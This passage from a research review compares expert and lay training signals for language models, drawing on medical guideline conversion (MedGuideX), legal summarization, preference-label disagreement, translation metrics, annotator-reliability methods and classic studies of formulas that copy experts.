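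A language model did most of the conversion. It extracted recommendations from 841 guideline documents and rewrote each as a decision tree, a series of conditions that ends in an action. A condition might be that the patient is at least 65, or that a measure of kidney function is below 30. The researchers turned the trees into 2,793 small computer functions that take a patient's details and return the recommended action.

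They used the functions to generate about 5,000 questions about patients, and another 5,000 in which changing one finding also changed the recommended action. They first trained the model, MedGuideX, to imitate worked answers to both kinds of question. They then used reinforcement learning on the first kind, rewarding the model for giving the action that the function returned.

The raw-text copy had no such practice, so its lower score cannot be attributed to the text alone. A control experiment was a fairer comparison. The control copy received the same patient questions as MedGuideX, with the same functions attached, and the same amount of training. The only difference was that a language model wrote the control's training answers directly from the guideline, without running the function. On diagnostic cases, the control gained 6.5 percentage points over the original model, and MedGuideX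 gained 8.7. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the gains were 5.6 and 6.9 points.

Taking the answers from the functions therefore helped, but most of the improvement came from what the two copies shared, including practice on patient cases and reinforcement learning. This suggests that developers may get more from asking doctors to apply a guideline to patients than from asking them to condense it further.

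The study also tested whether the model changed its decisions only when a change in the case called for it. Another language model wrote 100 cases based on guidelines not used in training, then made two edited versions of each. One edit changed the recommended action, and the other changed a detail that did not affect it. Given the guideline passage, MedGuideX answered both the original and the action-changing version correctly in 51% of cases, compared with 41% for the control and 35% for the original model. It also scored higher when the action should have stayed the same, with 59% against 52% and 47%, so it had learned more than to switch its answer whenever a detail changed.

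This is some of the better evidence of transfer, although the answer key came from a language model rather than physicians. The test also supplied the relevant guideline, whereas a physician's judgment includes knowing which guideline applies and when to depart from it.

No clinician wrote the decision trees, and the automated checks missed at least one error that a pediatrician would probably have noticed. The source for a rule on collecting urine from children calls for a catheter when a clean sample is not reliably available, but the function could recommend both methods at once. As a result, four of the six altered questions based on that rule had wrong answers.

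MedCaseReasoning, one of the four test sets, comes closer to clinicians' own thinking because it pairs cases from published reports with the reasoning steps clinicians wrote. Shen and colleagues used 897 of its cases for testing and none for training. MedGuideX's explanations covered 62.8% of the clinicians' steps, compared with 50.8% for GPT-5.0, an older OpenAI model. Although MedGuideX reproduced more of the clinicians' reasoning, it reached the correct diagnosis in 41.4% of cases, compared with 55.0% for GPT-5.0.

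Two physicians also compared MedGuideX's and GPT-5.0's explanations of 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They preferred MedGuideX for completeness in 36 judgments and GPT-5.0 in 3. But the researchers had chosen cases that favored MedGuideX's explanations and required those explanations to be at least 500 characters long, so the result is weak evidence of which model explains ordinary cases better.

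### Style learned from complete works

The most striking success for raw text comes from fiction and literary nonfiction. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 trained writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programs. The writers and three AI models each wrote 200- to 450-word passages in the style of well-known authors. The writers then compared pairs of passages, never including their own, without knowing which were human. When the models had only a prompt with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases.

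The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. They divided each book into passages, had a model describe what happened in each one, and trained GPT-4o to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. After this training, the expert judges preferred the AI passage in 62% of cases. No expert had picked out the best pages or explained what made them good, although the authors and their editors had already been very selective about what went into the books.

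The 131 lay judges preferred the AI passages in 56% of cases before fine-tuning and 68.9% after. They agreed with one another much less than the experts did, with kappas of 0.07 to 0.22 compared with 0.41 to 0.67. They also tended to favor prose that was easy to follow. One criticized an imitation of David Foster Wallace for its unbearably long sentences, although very long sentences are characteristic of his style.

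Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, report the same reversal among experts in an analysis with 516 general readers. They attribute it to the removal of habits that make AI writing recognizable, such as clichés. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. The amount of text available for an author had almost no relation to how often readers preferred the imitation.

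These results do not show that the models learned an expert's judgment about what to say, because each writing prompt specified the events, the characters and usually the narrator's point of view. Someone summarizing Dewberry has to decide whether to include the open questions, whereas these writers knew in advance what their passage had to contain. Success was also judged by readers' preferences, which is reasonable for fiction, but a lawyer may prefer a summary that turns out to be wrong.

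Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that literary writing still requires sentence-by-sentence judgment that no prompt can specify. Their results do suggest that a model can learn a skill from examples even if no one has put the skill into words. But an author's choices of words and rhythm are all on the page for a model to learn from, while a lawyer's choice of what to put in a summary may depend on facts that appear nowhere in the ruling.

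### When experts know more than the source contains

The German guiding principles illustrate the difficulty. In most of its rulings, the court decides a legal point that no earlier ruling covered, and the judges know which point is new. Steffes and colleagues note that the new point may not be clear from the ruling, and that a model without the history of the case law cannot identify it.

Suppose that 70% of rulings settle a new question, but nothing in their wording distinguishes them from the other 30%. In their summaries, the judges announce a new rule only for the first group. After fine-tuning, the model that imitates the judges best will give the announcement a 70% probability for every ruling. If it chooses the most probable next word at each step, as the model used by Steffes and colleagues did, it would announce a new rule every time and be wrong in 30% of cases.

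A judge summarizing a ruling may cite an earlier decision from memory, even though the ruling doesn't mention it. A model trained on such summaries learns where citations belong and what they look like, but unless it already knows the case law, it has no way to learn which decision to cite. Leaving the citation out would be more honest, but training rewards including one. Given a new ruling, the model may therefore cite a plausible decision that doesn't exist.

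The German reviewers found this kind of error. Some summaries cited decisions or literature that did not exist or had nothing to do with the case, and one summary was worse than the judges' version only for this reason. Training the model on rulings with the references tagged made it produce more references, but not more correct ones on average.

This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because language models also invent references for other reasons. To test it directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on the summaries as written and another on the same summaries with every unsupported statement removed. If the second copy invented fewer references, hidden knowledge would be a likely cause.

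An audit of the MedGuideX training data found answers that asserted facts about patients without enough information to support them. In the altered questions, the model had to infer a missing fact about the patient before giving the new recommendation. For 4,623 of these questions, the missing fact was a yes or no. Shen and colleagues found that both answers fitted the available information in 1,123 of them, or about 24%, yet the training answer stated one as the correct inference. Both led to the same recommendation, so a model could learn to give sound advice while asserting an unsupported fact about the patient.

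Sometimes the missing fact also changes the decision. One rule applied when an intensive care unit held three times its usual number of patients. With 30 patients, a usual number of either 12 or 13 would explain why no action was necessary. With 36 patients, the rule applies if the usual number is 12 but not if it is 13. Shen and colleagues suggest that when all the inferences that fit the evidence lead to the same action, any of them should be accepted. When they lead to different actions, the training answer should reflect the uncertainty, or the developer should drop the question. They have not retrained the model on corrected data to see how much this helps.

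Another remedy is to match each summary to the text the model is given. The models in the two later Indian studies could often process only part of a ruling at a time. Pairing each part with the full summary would have trained them to include information from pages they hadn't been given. To avoid this, Shukla and colleagues and Datta and colleagues matched each summary sentence with the most similar sentence in the ruling, then paired each part of the ruling with only the summary sentences matched to it. But similar wording doesn't guarantee that the ruling supports the summary sentence.

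A model that only selects sentences cannot invent a citation, but it can still mislead. The German reviewers found legal errors in 15% of LexRank's summaries, even though every sentence came from the court. The researchers suspect that sentences correct in their original context became wrong when placed side by side.

Background knowledge may also help. Datta and colleagues measured the share of names in a summary that also appeared in the ruling. When one model was first trained on raw legal text, this share rose from 65% to 84%. Without that training, the model had referred to a nonexistent "Supreme Court of Bombay". For Gemma-2-2b, the share rose only from 47% to 48%.

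Automatic checks are a weaker safeguard. Shukla and colleagues tried a program that scores how well a source supports each sentence of a summary. It gave the expert-written summaries of Indian and UK rulings average scores of only 0.49 and 0.37 out of 1, so they rejected it as unreliable for law. They suspect the program needed training on legal text. Some of the experts' statements may also have gone beyond the rulings.

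If so, deleting every unsupported statement could remove part of what made the summaries worth paying for. A developer could instead keep these statements and add the missing information to the model's input. The German model, for instance, could receive earlier rulings on the same question along with the new one. To identify what is missing, the developer could ask experts to mark each statement that relies on outside knowledge and name its source. Where an expert cannot name one, the developer would at least know that a model should not learn to imitate that statement.

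## Do expert labels teach something lay labels do not

Few lay annotators could write a court's guiding principles, but most can pick the better of two answers or mark a comment as abusive. Researchers can therefore give experts and lay people the same items to label, which allows a closer comparison than summaries do. Many studies compare only the labels, not the models trained on them. Models trained on different labels can still be similar if the disagreements are random and largely cancel out, but even a few disagreements can lead to different models if they all concern the same kind of case.

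### How often the two groups disagree

MultiPref is a collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers written by six language models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used it to measure how much the labels depend on which group a developer hires. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, so the "expert verdict" often depends on a rule for breaking ties. Jha's main analysis avoided such rules by using only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' in 23.6% of these. The groups chose opposite winners in 9.2%, and in the rest of the 23.6% one group called the answers tied. Jha considers 9.2% a minimum because comparisons on which each group agrees internally tend to be easier.

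It is less clear that expertise caused the difference, since two people can also agree by chance. Suppose every annotator, expert or lay, independently picks the better answer 82% of the time. Two of them will agree on the better answer in 0.82² = 67% of comparisons and on the worse one in 0.18² = 3%. When the expert pair and the lay pair are each unanimous, they will pick opposite winners about 9% of the time, even though all four annotators are equally accurate. Measuring how often one pair of experts contradicts another would require four experts per comparison, but MultiPref has only two.

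Jha's second dataset, a chatbot test called MT-Bench, gives another reason for caution. Its authors and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same answers. In 246 cases where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners in 8.5%. Neither group was lay, yet they contradicted each other about as often as the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref did.

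Some evidence suggests that expert and lay labels also differ systematically. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the MultiPref comparisons, and all three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' tastes from their training data, but has not tested this. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict in 24% to 45% of comparisons, depending on the judge, though the agreement figures exclude comparisons on which a judge was inconsistent.

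### Why a stable ranking says little about training

Jha also ranked the six models by how often their answers won, and the ranking was the same whether the experts or the crowdworkers chose the winners. The ranking averages thousands of verdicts, so when a change of annotators reverses some of them, the reversals that help a model can offset those that hurt it. Changing the annotators shifted the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and most adjacent models in the ranking were at least 2.5 points apart.

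The ranking could easily have changed. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping ranks. If more models were spread over the same range of win rates, the gaps would shrink. Jha estimates that using different annotators would change at least one model's rank in 28% of rankings with six models, 86% of those with ten, and almost all of those with twenty.

The ranking of ten Chinese-to-English translation systems depended on whether crowdworkers or professional translators scored them. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had both groups score the same translations from 0 to 6. Two of the ten "systems" were human translators. The professionals ranked both humans above every machine, while the crowdworkers ranked a machine first and one of the humans seventh. The crowdworkers' average scores all fell between 4.83 and 5.11,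 so small errors could reorder them, and each translation had only one crowd rating compared with three from professionals. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect too few ratings. But Freitag and colleagues also cite earlier work in which crowdworkers were more accepting of subtle translation errors, and more ratings would not correct that.

Training differs from ranking because a reward model learns from one comparison at a time, so each reversed label pushes it towards the other answer. Jha conjectures that the choice of annotators therefore matters for reward models, but did not train any. The effect could be smaller than the 9.2% suggests, because a model trained on hundreds of similar comparisons also partly averages over them. Random reversals would mostly slow its learning, but it would pick up any consistent bias in the labels, such as a preference for jargon.

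*ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, treating agreement among the four annotators as a sign of how strongly people preferred an answer. Accuracy on a separate test was 3.0 points higher than with ordinary training, so disagreement is useful information. Because the experiment pooled the experts' labels with the crowdworkers', it does not show which are better for training.

### Training on each set of labels

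In the mid-2010s, Cocos, Masino and colleagues asked crowdworkers who had not been screened for medical knowledge whether sentences from radiology reports described a normal or an abnormal ear (*Effectively Crowdsourcing Radiology Report Annotations*). The researchers then trained one classifier on about 259 sentences labeled by experts and another on the same number labeled by crowdworkers. On other expert-labeled sentences, the crowd-trained classifier was right 86% of the time and the expert-trained one 84%, which is not a significant difference. Training on all 717 crowd-labeled sentences, which cost less than $600 to label, raised accuracy to 90%.

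The crowdworkers did well partly because the task required less medical knowledge than it seems to. They averaged 93.5% accuracy on control sentences, which left experts little room to do better. Many reports reveal the answer in ordinary language, such as an "unremarkable" ear canal or a "thickened" bone. A program built to detect positive and negative sentiment labeled 70% of the sentences correctly after the researchers replaced a few medical terms with everyday ones. The test also left out 17 of the original 340 sentences because the two experts disagreed on them, and medical training may matter most for those. The classifier only counted words and short phrases, so it might have missed any subtler pattern in the experts' labels.

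Studies of abusive language give mixed evidence on whether expert labels improve classifiers. Waseem (2016) found that they did, and that amateurs were more likely than experts to label a post as hate speech. Lopez Long, O'Neil and Kübler (2021), in *On the Interaction between Annotation Quality and Classifier Performance*, report what looks like the opposite effect on classifiers. They reread 3,456 online comments that crowdworkers had marked as abusive and kept the label for only 1,581. Most of the others were argumentative, meaning that they attacked an idea or a policy without attacking people. A classifier trained and tested on the crowd's labels scored 62 and 65 out of 100 on two samples of comments, while one trained and tested on the researchers' corrected labels scored 54 and 59.

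Those scores show that the crowd's labels were easier to predict, but not which labels were more useful for training, because each classifier was tested on labels from the same source as its training labels. The published figures also allow a fairer comparison, in which both classifiers are tested on the corrected labels.

| Result on the corrected labels | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on corrected labels |
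|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments found, controversial topics | 22% | 5% |
| Abusive comments found, random sample | 27% | 12% |
| Flagged comments that were abusive, controversial topics | 37% | 54% |
| Flagged comments that were abusive, random sample | 37% | 47% |

The crowd-trained classifier caught more of the abuse, and the expert-trained one raised fewer false alarms. Much of this difference may come from how many examples of abuse each classifier saw. The expert correction removed more than half of the abuse labels, and a classifier that rarely sees a label in training predicts it less often. The "experts" were also the researchers who had devised the new categories, whereas the crowdworkers had followed an older definition of abuse. Crowdworkers given the new instructions might have made many of the same corrections.

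Machine translation offers a more recent comparison, with a much stronger model. Google trains models called metrics to predict the score a person would give a translation. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on either of two kinds of score. For one, raters, most of them lay people, gave each translation an overall score from 0 to 100. For the other, professional translators marked each error, with a minor error generally counting 1 point and a major one 5. The researchers then measured how often each metric agreed with new human scores about which of two translations was better, and how well it ranked whole translation systems.

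| Agreement with human scores | Lay scores only | Professional scores only | Lay scores, then both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single translations, English–German | 50.4 | 54.7 | 55.7 |
| Single translations, English–Spanish | 68.5 | 68.8 | 69.3 |
| Single translations, Japanese–Chinese | 54.5 | 56.4 | 58.2 |
| Ranking systems, English–German | 85.6 | 85.6 | 86.6 |
| Ranking systems, English–Spanish | 82.1 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
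| Ranking systems, Japanese–Chinese | 92.6 | 89.9 | 92.9 |

Professionals gave all the test scores in the table. Training on professional scores helped with single translations, by 4.3 points in German but only 0.3 in Spanish. It gave no advantage in ranking systems, and the lay-trained metric ranked them better in two of the three language pairs. This fits Jha's distinction between single items and averages, but here the researchers trained the models and measured the result.

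The two kinds of score also differ in method, and marking errors one by one may produce better training data whoever does it. Freitag and colleagues have some evidence that the scorer's profession matters too. When their professionals used the simple 0-to-6 scale, they ranked the Chinese–English systems in almost the same order as a separate group of professionals who marked errors, and quite differently from the crowdworkers. But this evidence is only about the labels, because nobody trained a metric on the two sets of 0-to-6 scores. Juraska and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, so a difference of a few tenths of a point could be chance.

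Lay scores also had the advantage of covering nearly 50 language pairs, while professional scores existed for only a few. On nine other language pairs, which expert raters had scored by a third method, the lay-trained metric was slightly better at judging single translations, scoring 54.7 compared with 54.2. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) found in *MetricX-24* that further training an earlier version of the metric on professional scores alone lowered its agreement on English–Czech, a language pair missing from the professional data, from 59.5 to 57.4. Mixing in some lay scores raised it to 60.2. However, the English–Czech test used lay scores, so it may have favored a metric trained on them.

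The choice of test can even reverse the result. When the same researchers compared training on lay and professional scores for Chinese–English, training on lay scores worked better on a test that lay raters had scored, but not on one that professionals had scored. A developer therefore has to decide whose standard is right before using either group's labels to test which are better. Juraska and colleagues chose the professionals' standard because they considered raw lay scores noisy and generally of lower quality. A more neutral test would measure consequences, such as whether someone following translated instructions makes a mistake.

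### What more votes can fix

If five lay annotators each choose correctly between two labels 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

or about 84%. The terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five of them are right. With 25 people, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

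Now suppose they all make the same mistake on 10% of cases. They are still right 70% of the time overall, so they must be right on about 78% of the remaining cases.

| Number of annotators | Majority correct if mistakes are independent | Majority correct if all are wrong on the same 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 83% |
| 25 | 98% | 90% |

Adding more votes cannot raise the last column above 90%. With five annotators, the two situations look almost identical, so a developer who checks only a small panel's overall accuracy would not notice the shared mistake.

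If the five annotators made mistakes independently, about 1% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong, compared with about 28% with the shared mistake. An expert who relabels a sample of unanimous items can therefore detect the shared mistake, which an expert who sees only disputed items would miss.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares lay and expert labels for hate speech in TikTok content. Six German-speaking crowdworkers who had passed a qualification stage labeled the content, and an independent expert then relabeled 120 of the items without seeing their answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the 120 items and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual crowdworkers more than the crowdworkers agreed with one another (average kappas of 0.65 and 0.47). We would expect this if the crowdworkers mostly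 made different mistakes. The result supports taking a majority vote on this task, although a single expert could make some of the same mistakes as the crowd.

The crowd labels that Lopez Long and colleagues corrected look more like a shared mistake. Of the 1,875 comments from which they removed the "abusive" label, 1,514 were argumentative and 273 discussed abuse without committing it. Extra votes from people who apply the word "abusive" in the same way would only have made those labels look more certain. Overall agreement would not have revealed the problem either, because the great majority of comments were never in question. The crowd's labels matched the corrected ones on 95.3% of all comments, but on only 45.6% of those the crowd had marked as abusive.

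### Estimating who is reliable

Majority voting counts every annotator equally, and it needs several labels for each item. Some methods instead estimate each person's reliability while the model trains. In Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues' *REALM* (2026), the training formula treats each label as a mixture of knowledge and guesswork:

probability of the label = β × p + (1 − β) / K

Here p is the probability the model gives to that label, K is the number of possible labels, and β is the annotator's reliability, from 0 for someone who always guesses to 1 for someone who never does. The method starts with an estimate of β for each annotator and adjusts it as the model trains, so β falls for annotators whose labels repeatedly get a low probability from the model.

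Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the formula multiplies each label's influence on the model by

β × p / (β × p + (1 − β) / K)

Suppose an annotator chooses one of four possible labels, and the model gives that label a 10% probability. If the annotator's β is 0.9, the label keeps 78% of its usual influence. If β is 0.1, it keeps only 4%. An unlikely label can therefore still change the model's predictions if it comes from a trusted annotator, but otherwise it has little effect.

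The researchers tested REALM on real crowd labels, including judgments of whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. For that test, they used only the 150 crowdworkers who agreed most with the correct labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, ordinary fine-tuning reached 84.7% accuracy and REALM reached 92.4%. With every available label, majority voting reached 84.9% and REALM reached 93.5%, not far below the 96.3% of a model trained on the correct labels. On a set of emotion labels from trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference. REALM seems to help to the extent that annotators differ in quality, and choosing only the best and worst crowdworkers made that difference unusually large.

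REALM assumes that each person is equally reliable on every item within a task. A lawyer who is excellent on trademarks and careless about procedure would get one β for both, unless the developer treated them as separate tasks. REALM also assumes that mistakes are random guesses. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this second assumption by simulating annotators whose mistakes favored particular wrong answers, and REALM still usually beat ordinary fine-tuning. But every simulated group included someone who was right 90% of the time, so no simulation had a mistake that everyone shared.

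REALM measures how well a person's labels fit a pattern the model can learn from the whole group, so it could underrate an expert when most annotators share a mistake. If nearly all annotators call argumentative comments abusive, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same. The formula will then rate those annotators as reliable and lower the β of the one expert who objects.

The method also needs a fixed set of labels, so it cannot weigh two lawyers' free-form summaries. It is weakest when there are only two options, as in a choice between two summaries, because guessing and knowing are then hardest to tell apart. On one simulated two-option task, it estimated a β of just 0.28 for an annotator who was right 90% of the time. The largest model in these tests had 780 million parameters, so larger models might gain more or less. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response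 Models* (2026) likewise infers annotators' traits from their labels and uses them in training.

### Which tasks need expert labels

The case for expert labels is strongest when people without training can't recognize what makes an answer good. A lay reader can tell from a radiologist's phrase such as "markedly dysplastic" that something is wrong, even if they have to look up "dysplastic". But a summary of Dewberry that omits the questions the Court left open still reads smoothly. A lay annotator has no reason to suspect that anything is missing, so even twenty-five of them would probably make the same mistake.

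Whether expert labels add anything also depends on whether annotators are judging a fact or a preference. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a view in which people's labels are evidence about some objective matter, such as whether an answer breaks a rule against giving financial advice. On that view, developers should choose annotators for their ability to judge the matter. But clients are better judges of which of two explanations they find clearer, and a lawyer's label would be a guess about their preference. Many tasks involve both kinds of judgment, so a developer could ask lawyers whether a summary is sound and clients whether they can follow it, and keep the answers separate.

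The value of lay labels also depends on how good the model already is. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that metrics and reward models already often outperform non-expert raters, and that only the best annotations can then improve them. Freitag and colleagues had found in 2021 that some automatic translation metrics matched professional judgments better than crowdworkers did. Even so, the best results on single translations in 2025 came from training first on lay scores and then on both lay and professional scores. Lay labels can still broaden coverage, for example to languages that no professional has scored, even when each label is less accurate than the model's own score.

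Expert labels are therefore easiest to justify for professional decisions where lay people tend to miss the same thing and the model will learn from single verdicts. They are harder to justify for material whose meaning is plain to a careful reader, for questions of taste, and for ranking systems that differ widely in quality. Hate speech and abuse fall in between. When the crowdworkers in the TikTok study were unanimous, they nearly always matched the expert, but those who labeled the online comments confused argument with abuse. For confusion like that, a clearer definition might help as much as a more qualified annotator, and it would cost less to try first.

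## How much judgment a model can learn from experts' choices alone

When a lawyer picks the better of two summaries, the developer learns which one the lawyer preferred but not why. A model trained on many such choices has to infer what the preferred summaries have in common. Under some conditions, it can become more accurate than the people it learned from. But some aspects of their judgment can't be recovered from their choices, no matter how many the developer collects.

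### What a choice reveals

Most reward models rest on one assumption about how people choose. Every answer has a score, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to pick the answer with the higher one:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probabilities to the experts' choices.

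When a model learns from choices between pairs of summaries, only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A lawyer who would sign either summary and a lawyer who would sign neither can therefore give the same label. Knowing what is good enough is part of expert judgment, but a model can't learn it from these choices alone. To teach it, a developer has to ask the lawyers a different question, such as whether they would send the summary to a client.

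A harder problem arises when two features always occur together. Suppose a summary's score is a weighted sum of its care and its length. In every training pair, one summary is one unit more careful and one unit longer, and lawyers choose it 88% of the time. The two weights must add up to 2, but the choices don't determine how to divide that total.

| Weight on care | Weight on length | Chance of choosing the careful summary when it is longer | Chance of choosing it when it is shorter |
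|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three models fit the training data equally well, and a million more pairs of the same kind would not change that. Pairs in which the careful summary is the shorter one would distinguish the models. Length is easy to measure, so a developer can look for such pairs or have someone write them. This is harder for a feature nobody has thought of, such as a habit of citing the statute first.

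### Formulas that beat the experts they copy

Psychologists were fitting models to experts' decisions long before language models existed. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, the patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that person's ratings. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only to check the results, not to fit the weighted sums.

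| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula copying a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Formula copying that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they copied for 25 of the 29 psychologists. When Goldberg built the formulas from about 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

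The explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on two days, while a formula always gives it the same rating. But a weighted sum also loses any sound judgment that depends on how the scores combine. Goldberg expressed the balance between the two as

formula's advantage = G × E × (1 − S) − C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

E is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses (0.46), and S is how well the copying formula predicts the psychologist's own ratings (0.77 on average). G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions (0.68), and C measures the psychologist's insight beyond any weighted sum (0.08). Compared with the psychologist, the copying formula gains G × E × (1 − S), or 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, which is about 0.07 and comes mostly from consistency. It loses about 0.05 because it lacks the psychologist's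 extra insight, which leaves it an advantage of roughly 0.03.

For the average of all 29 psychologists, the gain is only about 0.04, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The loss is about 0.05, so a model that copied the average did slightly worse than the average itself.

The formula that copied the psychologists' average judgments also reproduced the errors they shared. It was perfectly consistent, but its correlation with the diagnoses was only 0.33, when a weighted sum of the questionnaire scores could have reached 0.46. As a group, the psychologists gave some scores too much weight and others too little, and the formula reproduced those weights. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that judges' "common misconceptions" carry over into a model in this way.

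Later reviews broadly support the main finding. The copying model was more accurate than the experts in eight of the 11 forecast comparisons in *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020), less accurate in one and tied in two. The review recommends the method where experts' judgments are unreliable but have some validity. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) also found that models did better than people overall. The models did best where an objective outcome defined the right answer, and a summary of Dewberry has no such outcome.

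### What the experts had contributed

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test of whether a formula extracts an expert's priorities and applies them more reliably than the expert does. For each of five studies, Dawes and a colleague generated 10,000 formulas with random weights. They fixed only the direction of each factor, so that better test scores, for example, always counted in an applicant's favor. They also tried giving every factor the same weight.

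| What people predicted | People | Formula copying them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to shapes in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

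The figures are average correlations with the true values. Random weights roughly matched or beat the copying formula in four of the five studies, and equal weights beat it in all five. Knowing which information to consider and in which direction it pointed therefore helped, while the people's particular priorities added little.

Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was. The ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did.

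Whether a model outperforms the expert it copies can depend on how researchers code the information. In a study of 43 bank loan officers, the officers correctly classified 74% of firms as solvent or soon to be bankrupt, and formulas fitted to their judgments correctly classified 72%. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had a few extreme values, and 72% of the new formulas were more accurate than the officers they were based on.

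The older research is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a model can learn judgment from experts' choices. Someone had already chosen the 11 relevant numbers for the formula, and according to Dawes, choosing them is what takes expertise. A language model that reads a ruling gets no such list, so it has to infer from lawyers' choices that unanswered questions matter and an unfinished hotel does not, unless it learned this in pretraining.

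### Majority votes inside a language model

Language models can also surpass the people they imitate by removing inconsistency. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in human chess games from the site Lichess, without giving them the rules or any information about the players' strength. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third on games by players up to 1500. The first two reached ratings of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data.

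They did so only at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable outputs more often. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the rest are split evenly among six different blunders. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 10%. It plays no better than the average player if it samples moves at those rates, but finds the best move every time if it always plays the most probable one. This amounts to taking a majority vote of the players, which, like a vote of lay annotators, cannot correct a mistake that most of them make.

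The third model's rating did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues found that, in positions common enough to compare, the moves in its training games varied less than those of the weaker players. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes them. If the same is true of lawyers, a developer may gain less from pooling the choices of excellent lawyers than those of mediocre ones, because a smaller share of the excellent lawyers' mistakes is random. The researchers describe their result as "just denoising of errors" and offer no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert cannot.

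Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, 2025) tested the idea on invented facts so they could control what each simulated expert knew. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the trained model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But the researchers note that real people who lack expertise often share misconceptions.

They also studied a second route that does not depend on independent errors. A model can outperform every expert if the people who know a subject best supply most of the examples about it. Suppose a trademark lawyer answers 90% of trademark questions and 60% of tax questions correctly, and the reverse is true of a tax lawyer. Over an equal mix of questions, each is right 75% of the time. If both label the same share of the questions in each field, a model that reproduces their answers at the rates it saw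 them is also right 75% of the time. If each instead supplies 90% of the labels in their own field, the model is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 87% of the time.

This route could also protect a model from a misconception that most lawyers hold about trademarks, if those lawyers rarely label trademark cases. Abreu and colleagues could set how closely each expert kept to familiar subjects in the simulations, but a developer would have to control this by deciding which expert gets which case.

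### PrecepTron and the physicians it copies

PrecepTron, the grading model that Buckley and colleagues built, reads ordinary medical text, whereas Goldberg's formulas needed numbers as input. It also learned from far fewer examples than the chess models, which needed a vast number of games. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, separately for each scoring scale on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. The scores came from GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models.

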